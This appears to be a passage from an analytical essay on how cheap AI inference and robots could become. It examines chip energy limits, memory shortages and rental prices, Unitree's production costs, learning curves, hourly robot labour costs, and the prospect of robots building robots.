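Ho and colleagues put the ceiling for 16-bit operations at 130 times the B200's energy efficiency. A chip at that ceiling, still running at 30% of its peak speed, would use 0.006 cents of electricity per million tokens. How much the total cost would fall depends on whether the chip also becomes faster or cheaper.

| Chip | Cost per million tokens processed | Fall in cost |
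|---|---|---|
| B200 today | 15 cents | |
| At the ceiling, same speed | 14 cents | 1.06× |
| At the ceiling, 15 times as fast | 1 cent | 16× |
| At the ceiling, 130 times as fast | 0.12 cents | 130× |
| 130 times as fast, with a tenth of the fixed costs | 0.017 cents | 870× |
| Electricity alone | 0.006 cents | 2,400× |

These costs include hardware, building and staff but not idle time or profit, and they count prompt and output tokens alike. The three faster chips would also need memory to improve as much as arithmetic.

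If the ceiling chip costs as much as a B200 and runs 130 times as fast, electricity is only 5% of the total cost. Electricity becomes more than half of the total once the fixed costs per chip have fallen about 17-fold. Beyond that point, cheaper hardware saves little. Ho and colleagues point out that the energy limit caps how much computing a fixed budget can buy, however cheap chips become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar could buy at most about 10²² 16-bit operations, or 50 billion tokens from this model.

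Part of a tenfold fall in hardware prices could come from lower profit margins. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make. It sells for $30,000 to $40,000, so selling it at cost would cut its price roughly fivefold. NVIDIA couldn't sell it for $6,400, however, because the estimate leaves out research, software and networking, which the company also has to pay for. The estimate is also uncertain because between 5% and 35% of the chips may fail during packaging, and each failure wastes the logic and memory inside. Even if the chip sold at cost, a tenfold fall would require halving the cost of making it. Memory accounts for $2,900 of the $6,400, so improving the logic alone wouldn't be enough.

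NVIDIA's margin also makes energy look less important than it is. A B200 running at one kilowatt for five years uses about $4,400 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 11% of the combined cost of chip and electricity if the chip costs $35,000, but 41% if it costs $6,400. If competition pushed chip prices down towards manufacturing cost, electricity would quickly become one of the largest costs of inference.

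### Does GATE set the limit too high?

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, allows much larger gains than most of the rows above. Its hardware starts at 10¹⁸ operations per year for each dollar of purchase price and can improve to 10²³, a gain of five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI got the maximum by multiplying the CMOS ceiling by the amount of energy a dollar might buy in future:

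5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J × 3.6 × 10⁸ J per dollar ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar

The energy figure assumes that the price of electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Dividing by an assumed ten-year life gives 10²³ per year.

The ceiling in this calculation is for 4-bit operations, but the starting value comes from the H100's speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The two aren't comparable. GATE's appendix mentions the 16-bit ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J but doesn't use it. With that figure, the maximum is

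3 × 10¹⁴ × 3.6 × 10⁸ ÷ 10 ≈ 10²²

which is four orders of magnitude above the start. Using 4-bit numbers throughout gives about the same answer. A B200 that costs $35,000 performs 8 × 10¹⁸ 4-bit operations per year for each dollar, and 10²³ is about 12,000 times that.

The original gap of five orders has four parts:

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| 16-bit efficiency rises from the H100's to the CMOS ceiling | 207 |
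| 16-bit operations become 4-bit operations | 16 |
| Electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | 10 |
| Ten years of electricity replace the purchase price as the only cost | 5 |

These factors multiply to about 170,000, which Epoch AI rounds down to 100,000. Only the factor of 207 comes from better chips. If electricity stays at 10 cents, the corrected maximum falls to about 10²¹, even assuming free hardware. If hardware costs as much per watt as it does now, the maximum is about 2 × 10²⁰, or 207 times the starting value.

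Epoch AI acknowledges that other bottlenecks could stop progress before chips reach the energy limit, and it lets users of its GATE model choose any maximum from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. The choice affects progress long before hardware reaches the maximum, because the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left. After a hundredfold gain, hardware would improve at 60% of its unconstrained rate with a maximum of 10²³, 50% with 10²² and 33% with 10²¹.

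### Why can prices rise while costs fall?

In 2026 the price of memory rose several-fold although the product had hardly changed. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this price was the chip's nineteenth monthly record in a row and more than double the price a year earlier. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of the world's advanced memory, and they have moved production towards AI. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports, using figures from the research firm Counterpoint, that third-quarter revenue from all DRAM was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments grew only about 4%. The average price per unit shipped therefore rose about 4.5-fold, though some of that probably reflects a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

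AI chips use a lot of this memory. It makes up 63% of their component costs, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the memory in a B200 doubled in price, the chip would cost 45% more to make, which would cancel about a year of normal progress in price-performance.

The shortage may last for years. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst to continue until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). He sells memory, so he isn't a neutral forecaster, but adding supply does take a long time. A new factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to a study cited in *GATE*. Factories also cost tens of billions of dollars, and manufacturers are cautious about building them because demand could collapse before they open,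 according to *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs* (Lichtenberg and Kumar, 2026).

In GATE, if computing capacity grows by a fraction x of the existing stock in a year, the average cost of each new unit rises by a factor of

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)

where a measures how long the industry takes to adjust and χ how steeply costs rise. With a = 1 and χ = 3, doubling capacity in a year makes each new unit 2.3 times as expensive, and growing it 3.4-fold makes each one 5.3 times as expensive. These example values seem too steep for the recent past, because the stock of AI computing grew more than threefold a year while price-performance kept improving. The memory shortage suggests that the industry may now be less able to absorb such growth.

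Old chips have also become more expensive to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year rental of an H100, a chip first sold in 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By August, the median rate for short-term rentals was $3.38 for an H100 and $6.22 for a B200, according to Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power. EconoTimes' figure of $9.52 for a B200 in November comes from a different index, so the increase since August is uncertain. At $9.52 an hour, the cost in the earlier calculation rises from 15 cents per million tokens to 78 cents.

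Demand seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other companies process grows about tenfold. If all chips were already busy and demand at present prices grew tenfold, prices would have to rise until buyers gave up two thirds of the tokens they wanted. That is probably too pessimistic, because an unknown share of the tokens comes from small, cheap models.

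Prompt length also affects whether there is a shortage. The NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips in use at the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion output tokens per second running Kimi K2.6 with short prompts, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens. Epoch AI estimates that software engineers alone might want between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second if they all used AI as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. Using agents to work on large programs could therefore be expensive even while chips have plenty of capacity for short questions.

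A more efficient chip doesn't lower the market price of tokens while buyers want more tokens than all the chips can produce. The chip's owner can sell tokens at the same price as everyone else and keep the saving, or NVIDIA can charge more for the chip. Akash Network cites a report in *The Information* that NVIDIA plans to raise the prices of its large systems by about 17% from early 2027. Token prices fall when new capacity catches up with demand and sellers have to compete for customers.

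AI companies have less room to cut prices than NVIDIA does. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter, according to Sacra, a research firm. Anthropic blamed the decline mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. The spending covers more than serving customers, so the ratio isn't a gross margin. If Anthropic had charged only enough to cover this spending, its prices would have been 42% lower.

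Cheaper tokens may not reduce companies' bills. Lichtenberg and Kumar cite the research firm Gartner's warning that even a 90% fall in inference costs wouldn't make AI cheaper for companies, because agents use far more tokens per task and sellers will keep some of the savings. Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months.

Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the investment prompted by the memory shortage could leave the industry with too many factories. Companies with idle factories often sell for less than the full cost of production, since any price above the cost of materials and energy brings in some money. Inference prices could then fall sharply even if chips didn't improve.

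### Three scenarios for hardware

The table shows estimates of how much the cost of producing a token could fall with better hardware, if electricity prices, profit margins and the model itself stay the same.

| Scenario | Fall in energy per operation | Fall in cost per token | Assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better design on present processes | Up to 10× | 1.4× to 7× | Low end: memory stays the same. High end: memory provides five times the bandwidth per dollar | An H100 has about ten times the transistors per operation that a bare multiplier needs. AI has so far shrunk individual circuits by 8% to 25%. The better memory exists only as a proposed design |
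| CMOS ceiling | 10× to 130× | 10× to 130×, or up to 870× if fixed costs per chip fall tenfold | Speed rises as much as efficiency, and memory keeps up | Physical models that disagree about the ceiling. No working chip comes close to the higher figure |
| New devices | Possibly several orders of magnitude | No reliable estimate | Factories can make the devices in large numbers for less per operation than silicon | Adiabatic silicon has saved less than half the energy. Superconducting switches save 20- to 30-fold including cooling, but only in small circuits |

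Chips with a model's weights wired in don't fit neatly into the table, because they use ordinary transistors. If Taalas' HC1 really costs a twentieth as much to build as existing systems, it could save more money than better general-purpose chips would, but only for a small model that stays in use for years.

New devices would have to be cheap as well as efficient to lower the price of inference much. At the CMOS ceiling with today's fixed costs, electricity is about 5% of the cost of a token, so a device that used a thousand times less energy but cost as much and ran no faster would cut the cost of a token by only about 5%.

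Gains from algorithms multiply those in the table. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut costs threefold each year. Two more years at that rate would cut costs ninefold, more than the best case for better design on present processes. If hardware also became seven times cheaper to use over those two years, costs would fall 63-fold in total. Some of these gains may overlap, because better memory saves less when algorithms read less from it.

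Even a sevenfold fall in cost could be hard to see in prices while chips are scarce. In late November, renting a B200 already cost about five times what a large company pays to own and run a similar chip.

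## How cheap could robots become?

A robot needs an AI model to decide what to do, so cheaper inference makes it cheaper to run. But most of its purchase price goes to motors, gears and metal, which have fallen in price much more slowly than computing.

People often confuse a robot's list price, production cost and installed cost. The list price is what a customer pays for one machine, and the production cost is what the maker spends on parts and assembly. The installed cost is higher than either because it also includes tools, software, safety equipment and engineers to set the robot up.

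### Industrial arms

Factories have used robot arms for welding, painting and moving parts since the 1960s. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) reports that the price of an industrial robot in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005. Adjusted for quality, the price fell to about a fifth of its 1990 level, or about 10% a year. By comparison, price-performance in AI chips improves by 30% to 40% a year.

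The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted more than 600,000 new robot arms in 2025, 11% more than the year before. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values one year's installations at $16.7 billion. If that figure is for 2024, when factories installed about 540,000 arms, the average price was about $31,000.

A common industry rule is that the whole installation costs about three times as much as the arm, or $93,000 here. Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this is partly because ordinary arms can't see or think, so engineers have to program every motion in advance. If AI halved the costs other than the arm, the installation would be a third cheaper, even with no improvement in the arm.

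### What humanoids cost in 2026

Most of the recent excitement is about humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape. The prices below come mainly from eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* and Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*.

| Robot | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 Air | $4,300 in China | On sale |
| Unitree G1 (child-sized) | $13,500 | On sale |
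| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | Early-access orders |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | On sale |
| Unitree H2 Plus | $100,000 | Through the sales team only |
| Tesla Optimus | $20,000 (reported target) | Not sold outside Tesla |
| Agility Digit | About $300,000 per robot ordered | Multi-year orders |
| Figure | No public price | About 150 shipped in 2025 |

The Digit figure comes from *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事* (Chen, 2026), which reports orders worth more than $300 million for about 1,000 robots. Such contracts probably include software and support, so the figure is closer than the others to the price of a working installation.

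Few companies sell many humanoids. Unitree, a Chinese company, shipped 9 in 2023, 537 in 2024 and 5,511 in 2025, according to Chen. Unitree estimates in its prospectus that Figure and Agility each shipped about 150 in 2025, which neither has confirmed. AgiBot, another Chinese company, has since overtaken Unitree. It shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 43.1% of the world market, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That share implies that about 22,500 were shipped worldwide in those six months.

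These robots have done little factory work so far. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reports that customers use them mainly for commercial shows and research. Low list prices therefore don't yet show that a humanoid can do a worker's job cheaply.

### How much does a humanoid cost to make?

Unitree sold shares to the public in August 2026 and had to publish its accounts, which give the best evidence on production costs. TMTPost's *宇树科技IPO，五个关键判断* estimates the cost of each robot by multiplying the average price by one minus the gross margin, where the gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs. The table extends the method to 2023 and converts at 6.9 yuan to the dollar.

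| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Gross margin | Production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | $86,000 | 87.7% | $10,600 |
| 2024 | 412 | $37,600 | 69.3% | $11,600 |
| 2025 | 5,215 | $24,100 | 63.2% | $8,900 |

Unitree's average price fell 72% in two years, but its production cost fell only 16%. Most of the price drop came from Unitree accepting a smaller margin. The 2023 figures cover just five robots, so they are a weak baseline. From 2024 to 2025, lower production costs account for about 60% of the price drop.

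Unitree's margins are still shrinking. ifeng's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) reports that its quarterly gross margin across all products fell from 58.4% to 50.6% during the first three quarters of 2026. If production costs stayed the same, prices fell by 16%. Buyers benefit, but Unitree can cut prices this way only until the margin is gone.

### Which parts are getting cheaper?

Joints are the largest expense. A typical one contains an electric motor, gears that slow the motor's rotation and increase its turning force, bearings, a position sensor and control electronics. An adult-sized humanoid needs about 30 joints, not counting those in the fingers. William Blair's *The sub 10 dollar hourly wage*, an investment bank's forecast, attributes more than half the cost of building a humanoid to joints and their actuators (the motors and gears).

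| Part | Direction of cost |
|---|---|
| Joints | Falling with larger orders and simpler designs, but the gears need precise machining |
| Hands | Still expensive, because each contains many small motors and few companies make them in large numbers |
| Cameras and other sensors | Much cheaper than a decade ago, thanks to phones and cars |
| Battery | Battery packs for cars cost about 90% less than in 2010, so two kilowatt-hours now cost a few hundred dollars |
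| Computer | Arithmetic is getting cheaper, but memory rose sharply in price in 2026 |

The robot parts that have fallen most in price are those also used in phones and cars, which sell in the millions. Robot joints and hands have no comparable mass market, so their costs depend more on the growth of robotics itself.

Design choices also affect cost. According to TMTPost, Unitree uses compact planetary gears and avoids planetary roller screws, which convert rotation into straight-line motion and are among the most expensive parts of Tesla's Optimus. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins* reports that Unitree makes its own motors, gears and hands, and uses the same joint technology in its four-legged robots. The company therefore keeps the profit that other robot makers pay to suppliers.

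### Do robots follow a steep learning curve?

Forecasts of very cheap robots usually rely on a learning curve. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as happened with solar panels. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in production would lower the cost of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000. Todd argues that the cost could eventually reach $1,000, because a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, but doubles this estimate to $2,000 to allow for parts that need fine control.

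Unitree's accounts allow a rough test of the 20%. The total number of humanoids it had sold grew from 417 to 5,632 during 2025, or 3.8 doublings, while the production cost fell 23%, or only 7% per doubling. But Unitree had already learned to make joints for its four-legged robots, so counting humanoids alone exaggerates how much its experience grew. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* gives sales of 2,403 four-legged robots in 2022, and China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives 33,294 for 2023 to 2025. With these included, total sales grew by only 1.7 doublings in 2025, and the cost fell 15% per doubling.

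The four-legged robots give a third estimate, a production cost of about $3,100 per robot in 2023 and $1,900 in 2025. These figures come from dividing the revenue in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (Zhang, 2026) by the number sold and applying the margins in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (Zheng, 2026).

| Evidence | Fall in cost per doubling | A $8,900 humanoid after ten more doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, counting only humanoids | 7% | $4,400 |
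| Humanoids, counting all Unitree robots since 2022 | 15% | $1,800 |
| Four-legged robots, 2023 to 2025 | 17% | $1,400 |
| Todd's assumption | 20% | $960 |

All three measured rates are below 20%, and they may still be too high. Unitree's main humanoid changed from the full-sized H1 to the much smaller G1, so part of the fall in cost comes from making smaller robots. One or two years of data from one company are also too little to establish a long-term rate.

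Ten doublings would also bring Unitree's total humanoid production to nearly 6 million. Todd's last step, from $10,000 to $2,000, needs about seven more doublings if each cuts the price by 20%, or another 150-fold increase in total production. Starting from 10,000 robots, the full fall to $2,000 would take about 1.5 billion. That could happen if robots came to do most physical work.

### The cost of an hour of robot labour

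The hourly cost of a robot is

purchase price ÷ working hours over its life + energy + maintenance + supervision + inference

If a $20,000 robot works for 20,000 hours, or about three years at 18 hours a day, its purchase price comes to $1.00 an hour. Todd assumes that the robot draws 300 watts, which costs 3 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Todd also assumes that yearly maintenance costs a third of the purchase price, which adds up to the full price of the robot over three years.

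General Robots, a robotics newsletter, budgets $2,000 per robot per year for supervision, partly because one person can look after 20 robots in a tenth of their working time. If a robot runs 18 hours a day, that is 30 cents an hour. Todd estimates that controlling the robot might take 180,000 tokens an hour. Those tokens cost about $10 in early 2025 at the price of OpenAI's o1, and 72 cents at the $4 per million that Moonshot charges for Kimi K2.6.

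| Cost per working hour | $20,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Energy | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Maintenance | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Supervision | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Inference | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| **Total** | **$3.05** | **$1.25** |

Purchase and maintenance make up two thirds of the hourly cost of the $20,000 robot. Cutting its price tenfold reduces the hourly cost by only 59%, and inference becomes the largest expense. If inference also became ten times cheaper, the $2,000 robot would cost 60 cents an hour, and half of that would be supervision.

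The low totals depend on long working days. A $20,000 robot that works a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, and still lasts three years, costs $8.41 an hour, close to William Blair's forecast of less than $10 by the early 2030s. A home robot may work even less. The NEO runs for four hours on a charge, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025). If it did four hours of chores every day, its $499 monthly subscription would cost about $4 an hour.

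Human help would add much more to the cost than any of these terms. If a remote operator who earns $30 an hour takes over for six minutes of every hour, that adds $3.00 an hour and doubles the hourly cost of the $20,000 robot. A robot that works half as fast as a person also costs twice as much per task as one that matches a person's speed.

Some forecasts leave out most of these terms. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future* estimates a cost of 25 cents an hour for a $10,000 robot that works 22 hours a day for five years, but this is only the purchase price divided by the hours worked. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in six weeks. That is correct only if the robot costs nothing to run and works around the clock at human speed.

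### What sets the floor?

Physics limits the cost of a robot much less clearly than it limits the energy of a computation, because mechanical work has no close counterpart to the Landauer limit. Lifting a 10-kilogram box by one metre takes at least 98 joules, but a machine could recover this energy when it lowers the box. Moving the box sideways has no fixed minimum energy, because engineers can in principle keep reducing friction. The energy needed to cut or bend metal depends on the material and the method.

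A more efficient robot would save very little money. Lifting 300 such boxes in an hour takes 29 kilojoules, while a 300-watt robot uses 1,080. A perfectly efficient robot would cut the 3-cent hourly electricity bill by 97%.

Materials set a firmer lower limit on a robot's cost. Suppose a 75-kilogram robot contains 45 kg of aluminium and steel at $3 per kg, 7 kg of copper at $12, 3 kg of neodymium magnets at $80, 10 kg of battery materials at $10 and 10 kg of plastic at $2. The total is about $580. The magnets are the most promising place to save, because they make up about 40% of the cost but 4% of the weight.

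Producing those materials and shaping the parts might take 150 megajoules per kilogram, or about 3,100 kilowatt-hours for the whole robot. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy costs $310, much of which is already included in the price of the materials. Better technology can't reduce this energy use by orders of magnitude. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and the chemical minimum is about 6, whereas today's best chips use about 300,000 times the gate-level Landauer limit.

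Wear limits how many hours of work the materials provide. The precise, flexible gears in many robot joints last a little over 10,000 hours, so a robot that works for 20,000 hours may need a new set halfway through. If joints make up half of a $20,000 robot's price, replacing them after 10,000 hours costs 50 cents per hour over the robot's life, which is half of the maintenance cost in the table. Longer-lasting gears could save more than a more efficient motor.

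If a robot needs $580 of materials and another $580 of spare parts, and works for 20,000 hours, its minimum cost is about 6 cents an hour plus electricity. Supervision and inference would add to this. Recycling could lower the minimum.

### Robots, cars and bicycles by weight

Cars and appliances show how close mass production can bring prices to the cost of materials. Vernon points out in *Rapid Construction Techniques* that Optimus weighs about 75 kilograms, a fifteenth as much as a car that sells for $20,000, Tesla's target price for the robot. The other prices and weights in the table are typical or approximate.

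| Product | Price and weight | Price per kilogram | A 75 kg robot at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | $600, 70 kg | $9 | $640 |
| Cheap car | $20,000, 1,125 kg | $18 | $1,300 |
| Electric bicycle | $1,500, 25 kg | $60 | $4,500 |
| Optimus at Tesla's target | $20,000, 75 kg | $270 | $20,000 |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500, 35 kg | $390 | $29,000 |

Todd bases the $1,000 figure on a comparison with cars, which is probably too optimistic. Much of a car's weight is pressed steel, which factories shape in seconds. A humanoid has dozens of motors and sets of precise gears, so an electric bicycle, which has a motor, battery and controller, seems a better comparison. A robot made and sold as efficiently as an electric bicycle would cost a few thousand dollars, about twice Todd's final estimate.

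### Robots that build robots

Replacing assembly workers with robots would hardly change the price of a robot. According to TMTPost, direct labour was only 8% of Unitree's production cost in 2025, while materials and bought parts were 82%. For a much larger fall in price, robots would also have to replace labour throughout the supply chain, back to mines and power stations. The remaining costs would be energy, land, ore and the return owners expect on their machines.

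Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that this could happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, making them much more productive. Robots then replace the workers, and factories can make more robots and factories without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that these factories and robots could double about once a year with present physical technology. In the last stage, machines that build with individual atoms might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings, and the limits natural resources would set, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

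The estimate of one year has the most support, because it doesn't depend on new physics or materials. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure by calculating how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and the owners reinvested everything. The calculation uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with other tables of each industry's buildings and equipment.

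A version with a single industry shows the idea. Suppose producing a dollar of output uses up *a* dollars of other goods, wears out *d* dollars of equipment and requires *k* dollars of equipment in total. The fastest possible growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

If a is 0.55, d is 0.05 and k is 0.6, output grows at a continuous rate of 67% a year and doubles in just over a year. Those inputs are illustrative round numbers, but Binder's full calculation also gives a doubling time of about a year. The doubling time is still well under two years with construction delays, and it is 20 months if people consume half of the output. Today's economy can't grow like this, because new factories would have no workers.

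Robot prices make little difference to this result. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would barely slow growth, because both make up such a small part of total output. Cheap robots would therefore be more a result of automated industry than a requirement for it.

Getting started would take longer. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, total output would take several years to double and electricity generation about four. Annual robot production could reach tens of millions within a few years. Todd suggests using existing car factories to start faster. They make about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year, and if they could make half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would produce about 840 million robots a year. Todd thinks this might take less than five years, whereas going from 10,000 robots to a billion by doubling every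 year would take 17 years.

### Would robots become cheap straight away?

Robots probably won't become cheaper right away. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. This is already happening with chips, whose rental prices rose in 2026 while the technology improved.

Interest would also keep the price of robot labour above its cost. In an economy that doubles every year, an owner can turn one machine into two in that time, so nobody would rent a machine out for much less than that return. For a $2,000 robot, a 100% yearly return adds about 30 cents to each hour of work, three times the hourly share of the robot's purchase cost. The price approaches the cost of energy and materials only when growth slows.

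### How many more chips could robots make?

The same argument applies to the chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chips and factories. It holds even if chip designs never improve, because a second identical factory doubles output.

Forethought estimates that energy collected on Earth could support about five orders of magnitude more chip production. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought published this estimate in early 2025, and it assumes this share could rise 100-fold. It also assumes that solar power could increase the energy people capture 3,000-fold, which brings the combined factor to 300,000. Collecting all of the sun's energy in space would add nine more orders of magnitude.

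The factor of 3,000 is extreme. People use about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms, and 3,000 times that is roughly two thirds of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, oceans included. More modestly, covering 1% of the surface with 20%-efficient solar panels would supply about 50 times as much electricity as the world now generates. Combined with a 100-fold increase in AI's share, that allows about 5,000 times as many chips, or 3.7 orders of magnitude.

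The price of a chip falls by a much smaller factor than production grows. Five orders of magnitude is about 17 doublings. At the 14% fall in price per doubling estimated earlier for AI chips, computing would become about 12 times cheaper. If experience causes only half of that fall, as it did in wartime factories, computing would become about 3.5 times cheaper. The loop would therefore increase the amount of AI far more than it lowered the price of a token, unless it also made energy and factory equipment much cheaper.

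Chip factories would probably also double more slowly than industry as a whole, because each takes about two years to build and depends on lithography machines from a single company. At two years per doubling, even the 5,000-fold increase would take about 25 years.

### Objections and replies

**Dexterity.** Present robots can't do most manual jobs. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* lists greater dexterity, safety without fences, long running times and much lower costs as requirements for using humanoids at scale. Binder argues that hands matter less than control, since people with simple hook prostheses can farm and weld, and remote operators have done skilled work through machines since the 1940s. This is a good argument that hardware could be adequate, but it assumes AI that can do every kind of remote work, and no such AI exists yet.

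**Specialised machines.** The best humanoids sort about 1,000 parcels an hour, while specialised robots sort between 1,300 and nearly 3,000, according to The Robot Report. This is a strong objection to humanoids in large warehouses and factories, but not to automated industry, because Binder expects most of the robots to be arms, self-driving excavators and cranes. If specialised machines do more work per dollar, automated production would cost less than the humanoid figures suggest.

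**Mining.** Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output in a fully automated economy, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Oil would run short, but an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could still double in about two years. This argument is convincing about cost but less so about time, because a large mine often takes more than a decade to open. Production of some materials would also have to grow enormously. At 3 kilograms of magnets each, a billion robots a year would use about 3 million tonnes, roughly ten times current world production. Designers could switch to motors without neodymium, but these are usually heavier for the same strength.

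**Supply chains and tools.** A reader of Todd's essay objected that the flow of materials limits production far more often than the factory does. Binder's calculation addresses part of this objection because it includes transport and every other industry. But its table of 402 industries adds together machines that can't replace each other, so it can show enough machinery in total while factories wait years for one type of lithography machine. Automated industry would have to start making thousands of such specialised tools or keep buying them from human companies.

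**Tasks that robots can't do.** Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because workers from the other tasks could move to that one. By the same reasoning, if people had to do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold. Both figures assume that displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs and live near them.

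**Permits and politics.** Governments could refuse to allow the mines, power stations and factories. Binder replies that the profits would draw production to whichever country permitted it, and others would feel pressure to follow. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a summary of an interview with Binder, reports a doubling time of about a year even under heavy regulation. But a permissive country would still need imported tools and markets for its goods, and governments already restrict access to both. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving most new models of foreign-made advanced robots, according to Unitree's *宇树科技首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026). Models approved earlier, including the G1, can stay on sale.
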